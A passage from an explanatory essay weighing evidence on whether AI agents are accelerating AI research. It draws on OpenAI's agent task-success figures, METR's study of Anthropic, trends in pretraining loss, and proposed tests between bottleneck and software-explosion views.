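The economists Whitfill and Cunningham considered several reasons why an acceleration might begin and then die down. Developers might run short of data, experiments, or computing power to train or run models. Machines might also become better at research or at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other things. Whitfill and Cunningham did not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their estimates of the model's parameters very loose and a first draft. They therefore conclude mainly that little is known, and give no probability that such an acceleration will happen.

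### OpenAI's figures on its own research

Companies have begun to publish data that bear on the uncertain link. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent completed it unaided. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

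The agents were much better at some jobs than others. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. They succeeded at 29% of tasks that involved building the environments in which models are trained and tested, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). We would expect this pattern if Thorstad is right about bottlenecks, although the weak areas may also be the next to improve.

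Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. As they learned what agents do well, they may have given agents more suitable work, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. They may also have become more ambitious, which would hide some of the improvement.

People still supplied most of the important ideas. Researchers who worked on safety and on the later stages of training said people came up with all the main ideas behind two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, said they had developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

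OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. The researchers seem to value a given share of computing more than the same share of staff, which fits the view that experiments are becoming the scarcer input.

Use of the agents has grown much faster than measured progress. Each researcher's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from half a day. Yet OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of Epoch AI's capability index, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year in Epoch AI's longer series. Most of the extra work is too recent to have had its full effect, so the comparison may look different in a year.

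The agents may also be doing mostly the easier work. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. In METR's contest to speed up the training of a small language model, the two best agents achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, after people had already made the training more than 20 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the agents' ideas usable but many of them unoriginal. If agents can't make the harder improvements, adding more agents will bring little further progress.

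Ramez Naam, who had asked the Extropians in 1997 where the curve would level off, returned to the subject in November 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares OpenAI's data with popular forecasts based on benchmarks. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. Naam thinks benchmarks mislead because a machine has to be able to grade them, which favours tidy problems over real work. This is a fair criticism of the forecasts, but four months of data from one company are weak evidence about the long-run trend, and he had hardly any data from Anthropic.

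METR's study of Anthropic, by contrast, found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its conclusions that AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and that METR saw no bottleneck or diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most to the dispute with Thorstad. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redaction as a way to avoid showing others how to go faster. McCandlish also noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

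### The faster fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* also gives each model's average loss, before any later training, on samples of the company's own code held out of training. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. The first model to produce a run of groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%.

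Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the published scores of 13 models, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that range would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

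The acceleration looks large, but it may be unreliable because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens partway through the series. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Ord worries the shape of the curve could be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

The slow period before 2026 is also misleading, because OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, mostly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss doesn't depend on that stage. In an example IT之家 gives from his figures, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Part of the break in 2026 may therefore reflect a return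 to improving pretraining.

OpenAI credits the faster fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. In Burtsev's model, extra research and computing can speed up progress without making it self-sustaining. But OpenAI says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, and that a sudden run of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

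### Results that would favour each side

The clearest test would be to track how long each doubling of software efficiency takes once AI does most of the research, while the supply of computing stays roughly constant. If the first doubling takes three months, the sixth will take about 1.7 months if r is 1.2 and about seven months if r is 0.8. The difference would be clear within a year or two if companies published the efficiency of their models and the computing they used for experiments.

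A shortage of power or money could provide a similar, unplanned test. If progress slows in proportion to the slowdown in computing growth, even as companies run many more agents, that would support Thorstad and the view that machine researchers can't replace experiments. If progress continues at the same speed or accelerates, Forethought's case for a software explosion would be much stronger.

If OpenAI's agents continue to have low success rates at building training environments and serving models, that would suggest a lasting bottleneck, especially if people still supply the main ideas. If agents catch up in those areas and start to originate whole research programmes, the bottleneck will have shrunk. If spending on agents grows tenfold but the capability index rises no faster, that would support the critics.

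The loss curve will be harder to interpret. If the loss keeps falling steeply without a matching increase in computing, that would suggest research is becoming more productive. But no model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, and nobody knows how low it is. OpenAI expects the curve to flatten as models approach that floor, even though each small reduction in loss would bring a larger increase in intelligence.

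A few years of data could be enough to tell whether growth is accelerating, but probably not whether the ceiling for software is 13 orders of magnitude away. At one doubling every three months, software would improve by a factor of about a million in five years, which is only six of those 13 orders of magnitude. A ceiling only two or three orders of magnitude away would become apparent much sooner.
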